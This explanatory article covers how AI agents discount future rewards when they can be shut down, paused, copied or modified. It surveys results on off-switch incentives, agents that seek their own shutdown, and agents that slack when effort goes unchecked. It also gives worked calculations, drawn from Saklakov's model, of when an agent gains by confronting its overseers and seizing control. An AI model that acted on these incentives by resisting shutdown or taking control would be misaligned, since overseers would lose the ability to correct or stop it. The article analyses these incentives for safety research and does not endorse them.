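# How AI agents should weigh future rewards when they can be paused, copied or shut down

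## What is being weighed, and what can happen to the agent?

Planning agents usually compare earlier and later rewards by exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the rule in 1937, and it later became standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies agents that learn by pursuing rewards. The rule fits an agent that runs without a break or faces the same chance of ending at every step. Many AI agents fit neither description because their operators can switch them off, pause, copy or alter them, and an agent's actions can make any of these more or less likely.

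The underlying model, set out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), is a loop in which the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward is the number that the agent's objective assigns to what happens at that step. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does after every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average total across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

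A discount function changes that total by weighting each reward according to when it arrives. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes the function as the designer's choice of how the agent should value rewards at different distances in the future. Exponential discounting, also called geometric discounting, has one parameter, a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A reward now has weight 1, a reward one step away has weight γ, one two steps away has weight γ², and so on.

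With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, the weighted sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 100. This is called the effective horizon because the agent values the endless stream of rewards as much as 100 steps of the same rewards without discounting. Rewards after the hundredth step still carry about 37% of the total weight. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the horizon to 1,000 steps, so a small change in γ can greatly change how far ahead the agent plans.

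### Why discount at all?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the two usual reasons for discounting future rewards. It keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, and it makes the agent value present rewards more than later ones.

The first reason matters because an agent with no discounting and no end date can go badly wrong. Hutter describes an agent that earns holidays by working. Ten straight days of work earn 100 days off, 100 straight days earn 10,000, and only days off carry any reward. If the agent's lifetime is 110 days, its best plan is to work for ten and rest for 100. If its lifetime is endless, working a little longer before resting is always better, so it never stops working and never receives any reward.

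The second reason is often practical. Hutter notes that how long people are willing to run an agent depends on what it produces, so they do not want it to hold back good results for a marginal gain later.

Neither reason requires an exponential curve. Any weights with a finite sum would satisfy the first, and any weights that fall over time would satisfy the second. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that the standard form does not follow from rationality, and that Samuelson chose it because it was easy to work with and called its assumptions arbitrary. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that nobody has shown that a fixed discount factor suits general-purpose use, such as modeling human preferences.

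The exponential curve does have the advantage of time consistency. An agent is time consistent if, absent new information, the plan that is best now is still best when the agent reaches its later steps. A plan here specifies what the agent will do in every situation that might arise. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes how time consistency can fail. The agent takes the first action it planned, observes something its plan allowed for, and then chooses a different second action from the one it planned. An agent that drops a plan because it has just learnt that it will be shut down tonight is not being time inconsistent, because it has new information.

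People show the failure with money. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then reverse that preference a month later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. An exponential discounter cannot reverse its preference this way, because each day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor γ, however far off the reward is. With a daily γ above about 0.91, the agent waits for the $110 on both occasions, and with a lower one it takes the $100 on both. A theorem in the same paper identifies which other discount functions prevent such reversals.

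Another reason to give later rewards less weight is that the agent may not be running when they arrive. The hazard, h, is the chance that a running agent is shut down at the next step, and the survival probability, S(t), is the chance that it is still running at step t. Under a constant hazard, S(t) falls along the same curve as an exponential discount, which is why one symbol, γ, is often used for both. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) distinguishes γ as the time value of a reward from γ as the chance that the run continues when something outside the agent's control might end it.

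The difference matters once the agent can affect its own survival. An impatience factor of 0.99 is a setting that stays fixed whatever the agent does, while a 0.99 chance of surviving each step is a fact about the world that the agent can misjudge and can often change. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies a case where an outside party can end the run, with a probability that depends on the costs the agent has accumulated so far. If an agent discounts only for survival and then disables its off-switch, its factor rises from 0.99 to 1. A steady reward then adds up to an infinite total, so the first reason for discounting, keeping totals finite, applies again. A designer may therefore need both factors at once.

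A survival probability in a formula need not describe a machine's real chance of continuing to run. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives one from a signal that the agent is violating a constraint. The agent "terminates" in the calculation, but its hardware may still be running normally.

### What shutdown, pausing, copying and modification do to the rewards

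Shutdown ends the run permanently. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define an agent's death as the point after which the environment sends no more observations or rewards, so the agent has nothing to respond to and stops acting. They prove that, for an agent maximising its expected rewards, death is equivalent to entering a state it never leaves and in which the reward is always zero.

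Martin and colleagues show that, because of that zero, an agent whose rewards while running are never negative avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all the rewards are shifted down until they are negative, the same agent seeks death. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged only when every policy gives the same trajectory length, the number of steps an agent runs before shutdown, because each policy then collects the constant equally often. When actions can shorten or lengthen the run, a positive constant rewards staying on and a negative one penalizes it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* has a version of the same result, in which a constant shift in reward adds exactly one term to the objective, proportional to the chance of survival.

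Shutdown is also hard to learn about from experience. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stops and gets zero reward from then on. By the time the robot has evidence that charging matters, it can no longer act on that evidence.

If someone recharges that battery the next morning, the stop was only a pause, and the stream of rewards resumes where it left off. Whether the pause delays those rewards depends on the clock. On the agent's own clock, which counts the steps it runs, step 51 follows step 50 as usual. On the calendar clock, which counts time in the outside world, a pause can last a month. A discount function gives the same rewards different weights depending on which clock it uses.

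Copying an agent splits its stream of rewards into two or more streams that share a past. The usual sum of rewards covers only one stream, so it doesn't determine whether the agent should add up the rewards of all the copies, average them, or count only one copy's.

Modification leaves the agent running but changes its policy or the objective that assigns its rewards. If the objective changes, later rewards may be on a different scale from the one the agent used when it made its plan. Everitt and colleagues note a simpler version of this problem. An environment that contains the agent may alter the agent's algorithm, so the agent may not take the actions it planned.

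### Rewards received and states of the world

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch. The machine doesn't need a built-in will to live for this to apply. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that even a robot that is otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would stop it reaching its goal.

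But "fetching the coffee" can describe two objectives, and shutdown lowers their totals by different amounts. Suppose a robot serves an office every morning. One objective gives it a reward of 1 each time it hands over a cup. The other assigns a 1 to every morning on which the office has coffee, whoever made it. The first counts rewards that the agent receives, which end when it is shut down. The second counts states of the world, which continue after shutdown.

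As an invented example, suppose the robot succeeds on 95% of mornings, the staff would manage 60% without it, and γ is 0.99 per morning, so that a cup every morning for ever is worth 100. While the robot runs, its future is worth 95 under either objective. Shutdown lowers that value to 0 for the first robot and to 60 for the second. If a better machine with a 99% success rate will take over, the value after shutdown is still 0 for the first robot but rises to 99 for the second. The second robot would then do better by shutting itself down.

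An agent that counts states of the world, then, loses control when it is shut down, but the world it values continues. How bad the loss is depends on who or what takes over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a case of this kind, in which a robot tries to serve a human's interests without knowing exactly what they are. It can act at once, propose the action and let the human decide, or switch itself off. If the human blocks the action only when it would harm her, letting her decide is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either well or badly. The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is sure of her preferences and expects her to make mistakes has a reason to act without letting her decide.

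Counting states of the world creates its own risk, because it gives the agent reasons to arrange what happens after it is gone. The second coffee robot might fill the thermos flasks before its shutdown, or build another robot. Conitzer discusses an AI system whose main goal is to be shut down, and which might first launch other powerful systems to make sure the shutdown worked. Such a system would not resist being shut down, but it could still do a great deal of damage beforehand.

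The two kinds of objective also require different information. An agent that adds up received rewards doesn't need to forecast the world without it, because every missing step counts as zero. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that for agents with more general goals, treating the end of a history as death means someone must specify the value of a history that is cut short, since it isn't automatically zero.

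### Two meanings of "conditional on survival"

Even with received rewards, an objective has to specify how the chance of shutdown affects the sum. Valuing future rewards "conditional on survival" is a natural phrase for this, but it can mean two different rules.

Conditional-survival weighting weights each future reward by the chance that the agent will still be running when the reward is due, given that it is running now. The assumed-survival objective values each future reward as though the agent were certain to be running when it is due. If an agent has a 50% chance of still running tomorrow, when a reward of 10 is due, that reward is worth 5 under conditional-survival weighting and 10 under the assumed-survival objective.

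The choice between conditional-survival and assumed-survival weighting can reverse a decision. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but each time it carries a 50% chance that the run ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second, and so on. Under conditional-survival weighting with this discount, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth only 2/3, because the chance of still running halves at every step along with the discount. Wyeth and Hutter do not calculate the assumed-survival values, but their numbers give 1 for the safe policy and 2 for the risky one, because the chance of the run ending is left out of the sum. An agent using conditional-survival weighting therefore gives up half the reward at each step to stay running,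 while one using assumed-survival weighting gives up none.

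## When does a chance of shutdown act as an exponential discount?

A chance of shutdown acts as an exponential discount if it is the same at every step and the agent can do nothing to change it. To see why, separate the agent's impatience from its prospects of survival. Write δ (delta) for pure impatience, the factor by which one more step of delay shrinks a reward's weight even when nobody could ever switch the agent off. An agent with hazard h survives one step with probability 1 − h, two steps with probability (1 − h)², and t steps with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Conditional-survival weighting multiplies the two, so a reward t steps away has the weight

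δᵗ × (1 − h)ᵗ = (δ(1 − h))ᵗ.

If an agent discounts future rewards by a factor δ per step and faces a constant chance h of shutdown at each step, the two combine into exponential discounting with a single factor, γ = δ(1 − h). If δ is 0.99 and h is 0.02, γ is 0.9702. As long as the agent's actions cannot affect h, it makes the same choices whether that 0.9702 comes from impatience, the risk of shutdown or both.

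Hutter also remarks that a fixed chance of surviving each cycle makes a geometric discount appropriate. He isn't satisfied with it, because any γ introduces a time scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps that the designer has picked arbitrarily. That objection is fair when γ is chosen for convenience, but weaker when γ comes from a real hazard. If the agent discounts only for the hazard h, its chance of being shut down at each step, the time scale is 1/h, the average number of steps it will run. An operator could estimate this from records of past shutdowns.

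Real hazards are rarely constant, though. When the hazard changes from step to step, S(t) is the product of the chances of surviving each step. Suppose operators watch a new agent closely, with a 10% chance of shutting it down at each of its first ten steps and a 1% chance at each step after that. It has a 35% chance of lasting ten steps and a 32% chance of lasting twenty. An exponential curve fitted to the first ten steps would put the chance of lasting twenty at 12%, so an agent using it would badly undervalue later rewards. If an agent has a known shutdown date, its hazard is zero until the last day and then one. With no impatience, it would count rewards before that date in full and ignore any after it. No single γ reproduces either curve. An agent that is unsure of its hazard has yet another curve, which affects whether it keeps to its plans.

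### Counting shutdown twice

A designer can include a constant shutdown hazard in the discount factor or in the agent's model of its environment. Either gives the right weights, but doing both counts the hazard twice.

A designer can easily count the chance of shutdown twice. Suppose the designer sets γ to 0.99 because the agent has a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, then trains it on runs that also end with 1% probability at each step. The agent learns that no reward arrives after a run ends, so its estimates of future reward already include the chance of shutdown. Discounting those estimates by 0.99 counts it again, making the effective factor 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Rewards of 1 at every step until shutdown should be worth 100 to this agent, but it values them at 50.3. A reward 69 steps away is discounted to about a quarter of its value instead of half.

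The same 0.9801 would be correct if the designer had meant 0.99 to represent impatience, so finding the error requires knowing what the designer meant by 0.99.

If an agent's model of the environment includes the chance of shutdown, the agent has a motive to disable its off-switch, because it can expect more reward by doing so. It has no such motive if the chance of shutdown appears only in a fixed discount factor γ, since disabling the switch wouldn't change γ. Some proposed objectives try to remove the motive to resist shutdown by using weights on shutdown that the agent's actions can't change.

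### The price of a lower hazard

When an agent's actions can change its chance of shutdown, it must weigh how much reward to give up for survival. If it receives a reward of 1 at every step until shutdown, starting now, its expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − δ(1 − h)), where h is the chance of shutdown at each step and δ is the discount factor. A few invented cases show how much this value depends on h and δ.

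| Hazard per step | Value with δ = 0.99 | Value with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 33.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 |

With δ at 0.99, halving the hazard from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the value from 33.6 to 50.3. The agent would give up as much as 16.7 rewards now to halve its hazard. It would also accept a permanent cut of a third in its reward per step, since 0.67 a step at the lower hazard is worth the same as 1 a step at the higher one. The less patient agent would give up only 0.7 of a reward for the same improvement, because it gives little weight to the steps it would gain.

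The patient agent values removing the last percentage point of hazard most. Cutting the hazard from 0.02 to 0.01 is worth 16.7 to it, while cutting it from 0.01 to 0 is worth 49.7. Each further reduction is worth more because an agent that is already fairly safe has more to lose. Operators therefore do not make the agent indifferent to the remaining risk by making shutdown rare.

Still, the agent will give up only a finite amount of reward to lower the hazard, and it will accept a higher hazard for enough extra reward. With the hazard at 0.01, it would accept a doubling to 0.02 if its reward per step rose by 50%. Many ways of giving up reward to lower the hazard are also harmless. A robot that stops work to charge its battery is making the same calculation as one that stops work to disable its off-switch.

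How much an agent will give up for protection also depends on the hazard it believes it faces, which may be far from the true one. Martin and colleagues study an idealised agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. Each time the agent survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Only its own shutdown could count as evidence against this, and it can't learn from that. Suppose an agent starts out considering a hazard of 0.02 and no hazard at all equally likely. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the 0.02 hazard a probability of only 12%. If the true hazard is 0.02, the agent will now give up too little for protection.

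The agent becomes falsely confident only about risks it has taken. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can walk off a cliff at any time and never does. Its long survival is no evidence that the cliff is harmless, so it keeps avoiding the edge. An agent with access to records of other agents' shutdowns could also check its beliefs against those records, since it can observe those shutdowns.

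### When taking control pays

The most drastic way for an agent to lower its hazard is to take control from the people who can switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) works out when this would benefit an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.

Saklakov's agent earns a reward r at each step. While people remain in control, they shut it down with probability p per step, after which it earns nothing. At any step the agent can "confront" them. It then forgoes that step's reward and loses a one-off amount C. The confrontation always succeeds, and afterwards nobody can shut the agent down. Saklakov's discount factor γ measures only impatience, like δ in the table above, because p accounts for shutdown separately.

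If the agent never confronts, its future is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it confronts at once, its future is worth −C + γr/(1 − γ), since it loses C now and then collects r at every later step without risk. The situation doesn't change while the agent waits, so if confronting is worthwhile at all, it is most worthwhile at the start, and the agent therefore confronts either immediately or never.

With γ at 0.99, p at 0.01 and r at 1, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 − C. The agent confronts if C is below 48.75, or nearly 49 steps of reward. A less patient agent with γ at 0.9, facing a 10% chance of shutdown per step, confronts only if C is below 3.74.

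Even when C is zero, the agent must be patient enough to give up one step's reward for later ones. Saklakov shows that it confronts only if γ exceeds (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). This threshold is about 0.91 for a 1% chance of shutdown and rises only to about 0.99 for a chance of one in ten thousand, so even a very small hazard can lead a patient agent to take control when C is zero.

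In this model, a higher chance of shutdown makes the agent more willing to confront people. If p rises from 1% to 5% with γ at 0.99, the largest loss it would accept in doing so rises from 48.75 to 82.2. Saklakov keeps p fixed in the main calculation but recognises that an agent expecting people to move against it has more reason to act first. Saklakov argues that people who know the agent would lose nothing by confronting them also do best to act first, by shutting it down, so no peaceful arrangement is stable. This part of the argument is informal and assumes that each side knows the other's incentives.

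The most important assumption is that confrontation always succeeds. Saklakov does not calculate what happens if a failed attempt leads straight to shutdown, but the formulas extend easily to that case. With γ at 0.99, p at 0.01 and no other cost, an attempt with success probability q is worth 99q, against 50.25 for cooperating, so the agent would try only if its chance of winning were better than 51%. For the agent with γ at 0.9 and a 10% hazard, the figure is 58%. An agent that thinks it would probably lose has a good reason to cooperate, however patient it is.

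The fixed p is also unrealistic, because the chance of shutdown would presumably rise above the usual 1% if people noticed an agent preparing to seize control. An agent whose chances of success improve with time might also cooperate now and confront people later, a possibility that Saklakov mentions but sets aside.

Saklakov also proves that an aligned agent, one whose objective heavily penalises harming people or seizing power, never confronts. But the proof represents alignment as a penalty C larger than any possible gain, so the result follows from the definition and doesn't help in building such an agent. The model shows that a patient agent has a large incentive to take control when doing so is reliable and sacrifices little. This doesn't establish the paper's broader conclusion that a capable, far-sighted agent will turn to confrontation by default unless strong alignment or outside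 controls prevent it.

### What is being switched off worth?

These figures for how much reward the agent would give up to avoid shutdown all assume that shutdown is worth zero and that the agent's rewards while running are positive. If those rewards are negative, the agent seeks shutdown and the figures change sign.

If we subtract 2 from each reward, the agent that earned 1 at every step now earns −1, though its tasks and its relative success at them are unchanged. With δ at 0.99, its future is worth −50.3 when the hazard is 0.01 and −33.6 when the hazard is 0.02. Before the change, the agent would have given up 16.7 in reward to halve its hazard from 0.02 to 0.01, and it would now give up the same amount to double it. It would prefer even more to shut down at once and score zero.

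Martin and colleagues attribute this reversal to the fact that death's value of zero is not part of the agent's reward signal. When a designer subtracts 2 from every reward, the value of death stays at zero because no rewards arrive after death. The designer can fix this by modelling death as a state with its own reward and shifting that reward along with the others. If being off then gives −2 at every step forever and running gives −1, the agent avoids shutdown as it did before.

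Between these extremes, the agent would give up an intermediate amount of reward to halve the hazard. Suppose shutdown brings a single reward at the moment it happens. With δ at 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the agent would give up 16.7 to halve the hazard if the shutdown reward were zero, but only 8.3 if it were 50. At 100, which is what running forever would be worth, the agent would give up nothing, and above 100 it would have a reason to seek shutdown. An agent that values states of the world is in a similar position even without a shutdown reward, because it still places some value on the world after its own shutdown.

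Martin and colleagues suggest using the reversal as a safety device. An agent given negative rewards will destroy itself once it is competent enough to do so, ideally before it becomes competent enough to threaten people. Unlike most tripwires, this one doesn't require anyone to specify a forbidden condition and enforce it against an agent that may be clever enough to get round it, because the agent has an incentive to trip it. But they accept that a suicidal agent is dangerous in itself, and that giving it a safe way to end its run would be a serious design problem. If the safe way is slow, the agent also has a strong incentive to look for an unsafe one.

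### When rewards decide survival

In many jobs, the hazard of shutdown depends on how well the agent does. A trading program that loses all its capital stops trading. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this with a survival bandit in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with random payoffs. A survival bandit adds a budget that each reward raises or lowers, and the run ends when the budget reaches zero.

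Suppose an AI assistant is helping a person who will end the conversation if their accumulated satisfaction runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1 to their satisfaction. It can give a moderate answer, which has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of subtracting 20. Or it can give an extreme, very detailed answer, which has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100. The moderate answer adds 7 on average and the extreme one adds 4.5, so the moderate answer looks better.

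Now suppose the person's satisfaction stands at 10 and only one round remains. The run stops at zero, so the assistant's total can fall by at most 10. Its average gain is therefore 8 from the moderate answer and 9 from the extreme one, so it chooses the extreme answer. But the person may have to live with the whole loss of 100, and would have wanted the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, after the rule that protects a company's owners from debts larger than their investment.

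With many rounds left, the same low budget makes the assistant overcautious. It repeatedly asks for more detail, gaining one point of satisfaction at a time, because it would lose all the later rounds if the conversation ended now. Once satisfaction exceeds 20, a single bad moderate answer can no longer end the conversation, and over a long enough run the assistant settles on the moderate answer. The assistant's best choice changes from reckless to overcautious to sensible depending on its budget and the number of rounds left, even though the odds for each answer stay the same.

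A constant hazard can't describe this assistant because its risk of shutdown changes with the budget. A moderate answer carries a 10% chance of immediate shutdown when the budget is 10 and no chance when the budget is 30. A fixed γ would give tomorrow's rewards the same weight in both cases, so it wouldn't explain the assistant's caution.

Punishing disasters more heavily does not work, because with a budget of 10, the assistant loses 10 whether the disaster scores −100 or −1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer must instead reward an alternative that shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous action. Here, a large enough bonus for the neutral outcome would work, because asking for more detail is the only action that produces it. A bonus for satisfying the person would not work, because the extreme answer is the most likely to satisfy them. If every alternative shares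 outcomes with the dangerous action, the researchers cannot guarantee that any change to the rewards will rule out the disaster.

Planning further ahead also discourages gambling, because it gives the assistant more to lose. In the worked example, the assistant stops choosing the extreme answer once it plans somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds ahead. This requires a large increase in how far ahead it plans, and by then a low budget can make it too cautious instead.

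These results depend on capping the agent's losses at its remaining budget. If the last reward could be the full −100, the assistant with one round left would compare 7 with 4.5 and give the moderate answer. A trading fund's losses are capped this way because it cannot lose money it doesn't have. If an agent's rewards are only numbers in a training program, the designer may be able to subtract the whole loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also assume one resource, known odds and an agent that plans perfectly, so they establish what an ideal planner would do under these rules, but not how often real systems behave this way.

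### Working for later pay

A high hazard of shutdown can also make an agent less willing to do work that pays off later. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) derives how much an agent must value the future before it will put in effort that nobody can observe directly.

In Su's model, a person gives a long-lived AI assistant a series of tasks and pays a bonus, such as extra computing time, whenever a check confirms success. If a check confirms a failure, the bonuses stop for good. The assistant can work hard or slack off. Its average gain per task is u_H if it works hard, after subtracting the cost of the effort, and u_L if it slacks off. When u_H is at least as large as u_L, the assistant works hard regardless of its discount factor. When u_L is larger, it works hard only if its discount factor is at least (u_L − u_H)/u_L.

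Suppose the bonus is 10 and checks cover 80% of tasks. Hard work succeeds 80% of the time and takes effort worth 5, while slacking succeeds 50% of the time and takes effort worth 1. The expected payoff per task, net of effort, is then 1.4 for hard work (u_H) and 3 for slacking (u_L), and the assistant works hard only if its discount factor is at least 0.53. Su treats replacing the agent as a discount factor of zero, since a replaced agent has no future pay to work for. If the agent is replaced with probability h after each task, its discount factor is γ = δ(1 − h), where δ is the factor it would use with no risk of replacement. With δ at 0.99, the assistant stops working hard once h passes 46%.

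That figure is probably far too generous. Su's formula compares slacking once and then earning nothing with working hard and earning u_H forever, so it treats slacking as certain to end the bonuses and hard work as certain to keep them. But success in the model depends partly on luck. With these numbers, a slacking assistant keeps its bonuses 60% of the time, and a hard-working one loses them 16% of the time. Allowing for both raises the threshold from 0.53 to 0.95, and the assistant then has a reason to work hard only while its chance of replacement is below about 4% per task. The correction doesn't change the direction of Su's result, but it makes the effect of replacement much stronger.

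There is little evidence yet that real agents respond this way. When Su removed the value of staying on from a simulation of the full incentive scheme, the return on resources fell by only 0.1%. But the simulation did not test the threshold. Su explains that the bonuses were already large enough to make hard work worthwhile on each task, so the threshold was zero and continued employment added no incentive. Su also tested two language models on 60 tasks. The success rate was 90% without a threat and 87% when the prompt included a statement that the model's "bonus and continued employment" depended on success, a difference well within chance. But the models got every task right in three of the four task families, which left little room for improvement, and the threat existed only in the prompt.

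Su also warns that an agent with a valuable future has more to lose from shutdown. An operator who makes replacement rare to get careful work also gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid being replaced. Su would limit that danger by giving a new agent little authority, checking its work through several independent channels, and keeping resets easy enough that the operator never has to negotiate with the agent. Su considers an explicit requirement that the agent accept correction a stronger safeguard, and would add it to these measures.

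## Which discount functions keep an agent to its own plans?

Exponential discounting guarantees time consistency. An agent that weights rewards by a non-exponential survival curve loses that guarantee and needs another.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 how special the exponential curve is. He considered agents that use the same discount function at every age, so that a reward three steps away gets the same weight whether the agent has just started or has run for a year. Among these functions, only exponential discounting guarantees time consistency. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let the weights change with the agent's age. Write w₀(t) for the weight that the agent gives, at the start, to a reward at step t, and wₙ(t) for the weight it gives the same reward once it has reached step n. The agent is time consistent in every environment exactly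 when, for each n, there is a positive number cₙ such that

wₙ(t) = cₙ × w₀(t) for every t ≥ n.

For an agent to keep to its own plans, the weights it later gives to the remaining dates must equal its original weights for those dates, all multiplied by the same number. The ratio between the weights of any two future dates then never changes.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy stays the best. This proves one half of the result. For the other half, suppose the ratio between two dates' weights changes, so that the later date has 0.87 of the earlier one's weight at the start but only 0.77 at step n. If the agent can choose at step n between a reward of 0.82 at the earlier date and 1 at the later one, it plans at the start to wait for the 1, but at step n it takes the 0.82, although it has learnt nothing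 new. Whenever the ratio changes, the agent will reverse its choice in this way if the later reward is 1 and the earlier reward lies between the old and new ratios.

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If a weight depends only on delay, the weight an agent gives at step 1 to a reward at step t + 1 equals the weight it gives at step 0 to a reward at step t. By the theorem, that step-1 weight also equals c₁ × w₀(t + 1). Each step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor, 1/c₁, so the curve is exponential.

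Far more discount functions keep an agent to its plans if the weights don't have to depend only on delay. The agent can start with any set of weights and stay consistent, as long as the weight for each date never changes. For example, an agent that counts rewards fully until step 1,000 and ignores them afterwards is consistent. So is one that uses power discounting, which gives a reward at step t the weight t to the power −β, with β above 1 and t counted from the agent's first step. With β = 2, a reward ten steps away counts a quarter as much as an immediate one when the agent is at step 10, and 98% as much when it is at step 1,000. The agent knows from the start that it will become more patient as it ages.

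An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead does not reliably keep to its own plans, because its horizon moves forward with every step. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only rewards from the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on the longer it waits. At each step the agent plans to wait once more and then collect, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and collects 3/4. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth but seldom have this problem, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like these.

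### Survival curves of any shape

Conditional-survival weighting keeps an agent to its own plans. At step n, the agent gives a reward at step t the weight S(t)/S(n), where S(t) is the probability of surviving to step t. This is the starting weight S(t) multiplied by 1/S(n), which is the same for every future date, so the agent's ranking of future plans doesn't change. Adding impatience doesn't change the ranking either, because δ^(t − n) is δ^t multiplied by δ^(−n), which is also the same for every future date.

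The shape of S(t) doesn't affect whether an agent keeps to its plans. For example, the new agent faces a 10% hazard for ten steps and 1% afterwards. It gives step 20 about 90% of the weight of step 10, both at the start and when it reaches step 10.

If the agent's actions affect the hazard, the agent no longer has one fixed survival curve. The designer can then include shutdown in the agent's model of the environment and discount only by δ. This agent is also consistent, because the theorem covers every environment. But consistency doesn't make it safe, since a consistent agent that plans on Monday to disable its off-switch on Friday will do so on Friday.

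### When the hazard is unknown

An agent that doesn't know its hazard should average the survival curves for all the hazards it considers possible. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that uncertainty about the hazard can explain the discount curves that experimenters find in humans and animals. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, extended the argument to learning agents.

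The calculation uses a hazard rate λ (lambda), which gives the agent a chance of e to the power −λt of surviving to step t. For small values, λ is nearly equal to the chance of shutdown per step. Suppose that the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low rates more likely than high ones. Averaging over the distribution gives

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

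This curve is a hyperbola. It falls quickly at first and then flattens, because the agent is likely to reach distant steps only if its hazard is low. The curve changes if the agent has different beliefs about its hazard rate. Fedus and colleagues derive a survival probability of (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt) for an agent that thinks every rate between 0 and k is equally likely.

Uncertainty about shutdown need not make an agent inconsistent, even if it leads to hyperbolic discounting, the textbook cause of broken plans. Suppose, for example, that k is 0.1 and the agent must choose between a reward of 10 at step 10 and 12 at step 13.

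| When and how the agent compares them | 10 at step 10 | 12 at step 13 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5.22 |
| At step 10, restarting the curve | 10 | 9.23 |
| At step 10, updating on its survival | 10 | 10.43 |

At the start, both agents plan to wait for the reward of 12. At step 10, the agent that restarts its curve places the later reward three steps along a new hyperbola, gives it a weight of 1/1.3, and takes the 10. The agent that updates divides its original weights by S(10) = 1/2, which gives the later reward a weight of 2/2.3, and it waits as planned.

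An agent that has survived ten steps probably has a low hazard, and under Bayes' rule its average estimate of λ falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Restarting the curve discards that evidence and puts the estimate back to 0.1. Both agents began with the same uncertainty, so the inconsistency comes from the reset.

A reset would be justified if the hazard itself changed, for example because new operators took over at step 10 and nothing was known about them. But an agent that expected this change would put its chance of reaching step 13 at 1/2 × 1/1.3, or 38%, so it would value the later reward at only 4.62 at the start. It would plan to take the 10 and would keep to that plan at step 10.

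The same distinction applies to people's preference reversals over money. Fedus and colleagues suggest that people may be allowing for the risk that a promised payment never arrives. It could then be rational to prefer a smaller sum today to a larger one tomorrow, but to prefer the larger sum when both are a year away, because a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for another day. A person who reasoned this way would still wait for the larger sum when the year was up. Someone who switches to the smaller sum that day has restarted the discount curve, which uncertainty about the promise doesn't justify.

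### Learning with a hyperbola

Standard learning algorithms rely on exponential discounting because it ties the value of one step to the value of the next by a constant factor. Fedus and colleagues avoid this restriction by training one network to learn values for many discount factors γ at once. The hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay, is a weighted average of exponential functions γ^t, with weights proportional to γ^(1/k − 1). Averaging the learnt values with the same weights therefore approximates the hyperbolic value.

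They tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so larger rewards carry more risk. The agent trained without hazard but with a hyperbolic discount, then faced an unobserved hazard that changed from run to run. With k = 0.05, the mean squared error of its value estimates was 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single exponential discount factor. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the agent's beliefs about the hazard were wrong. With k set to half the true value, the error was 0.814, worse than the best exponential. When the true hazards followed a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and the best exponential agent's was 0.266.

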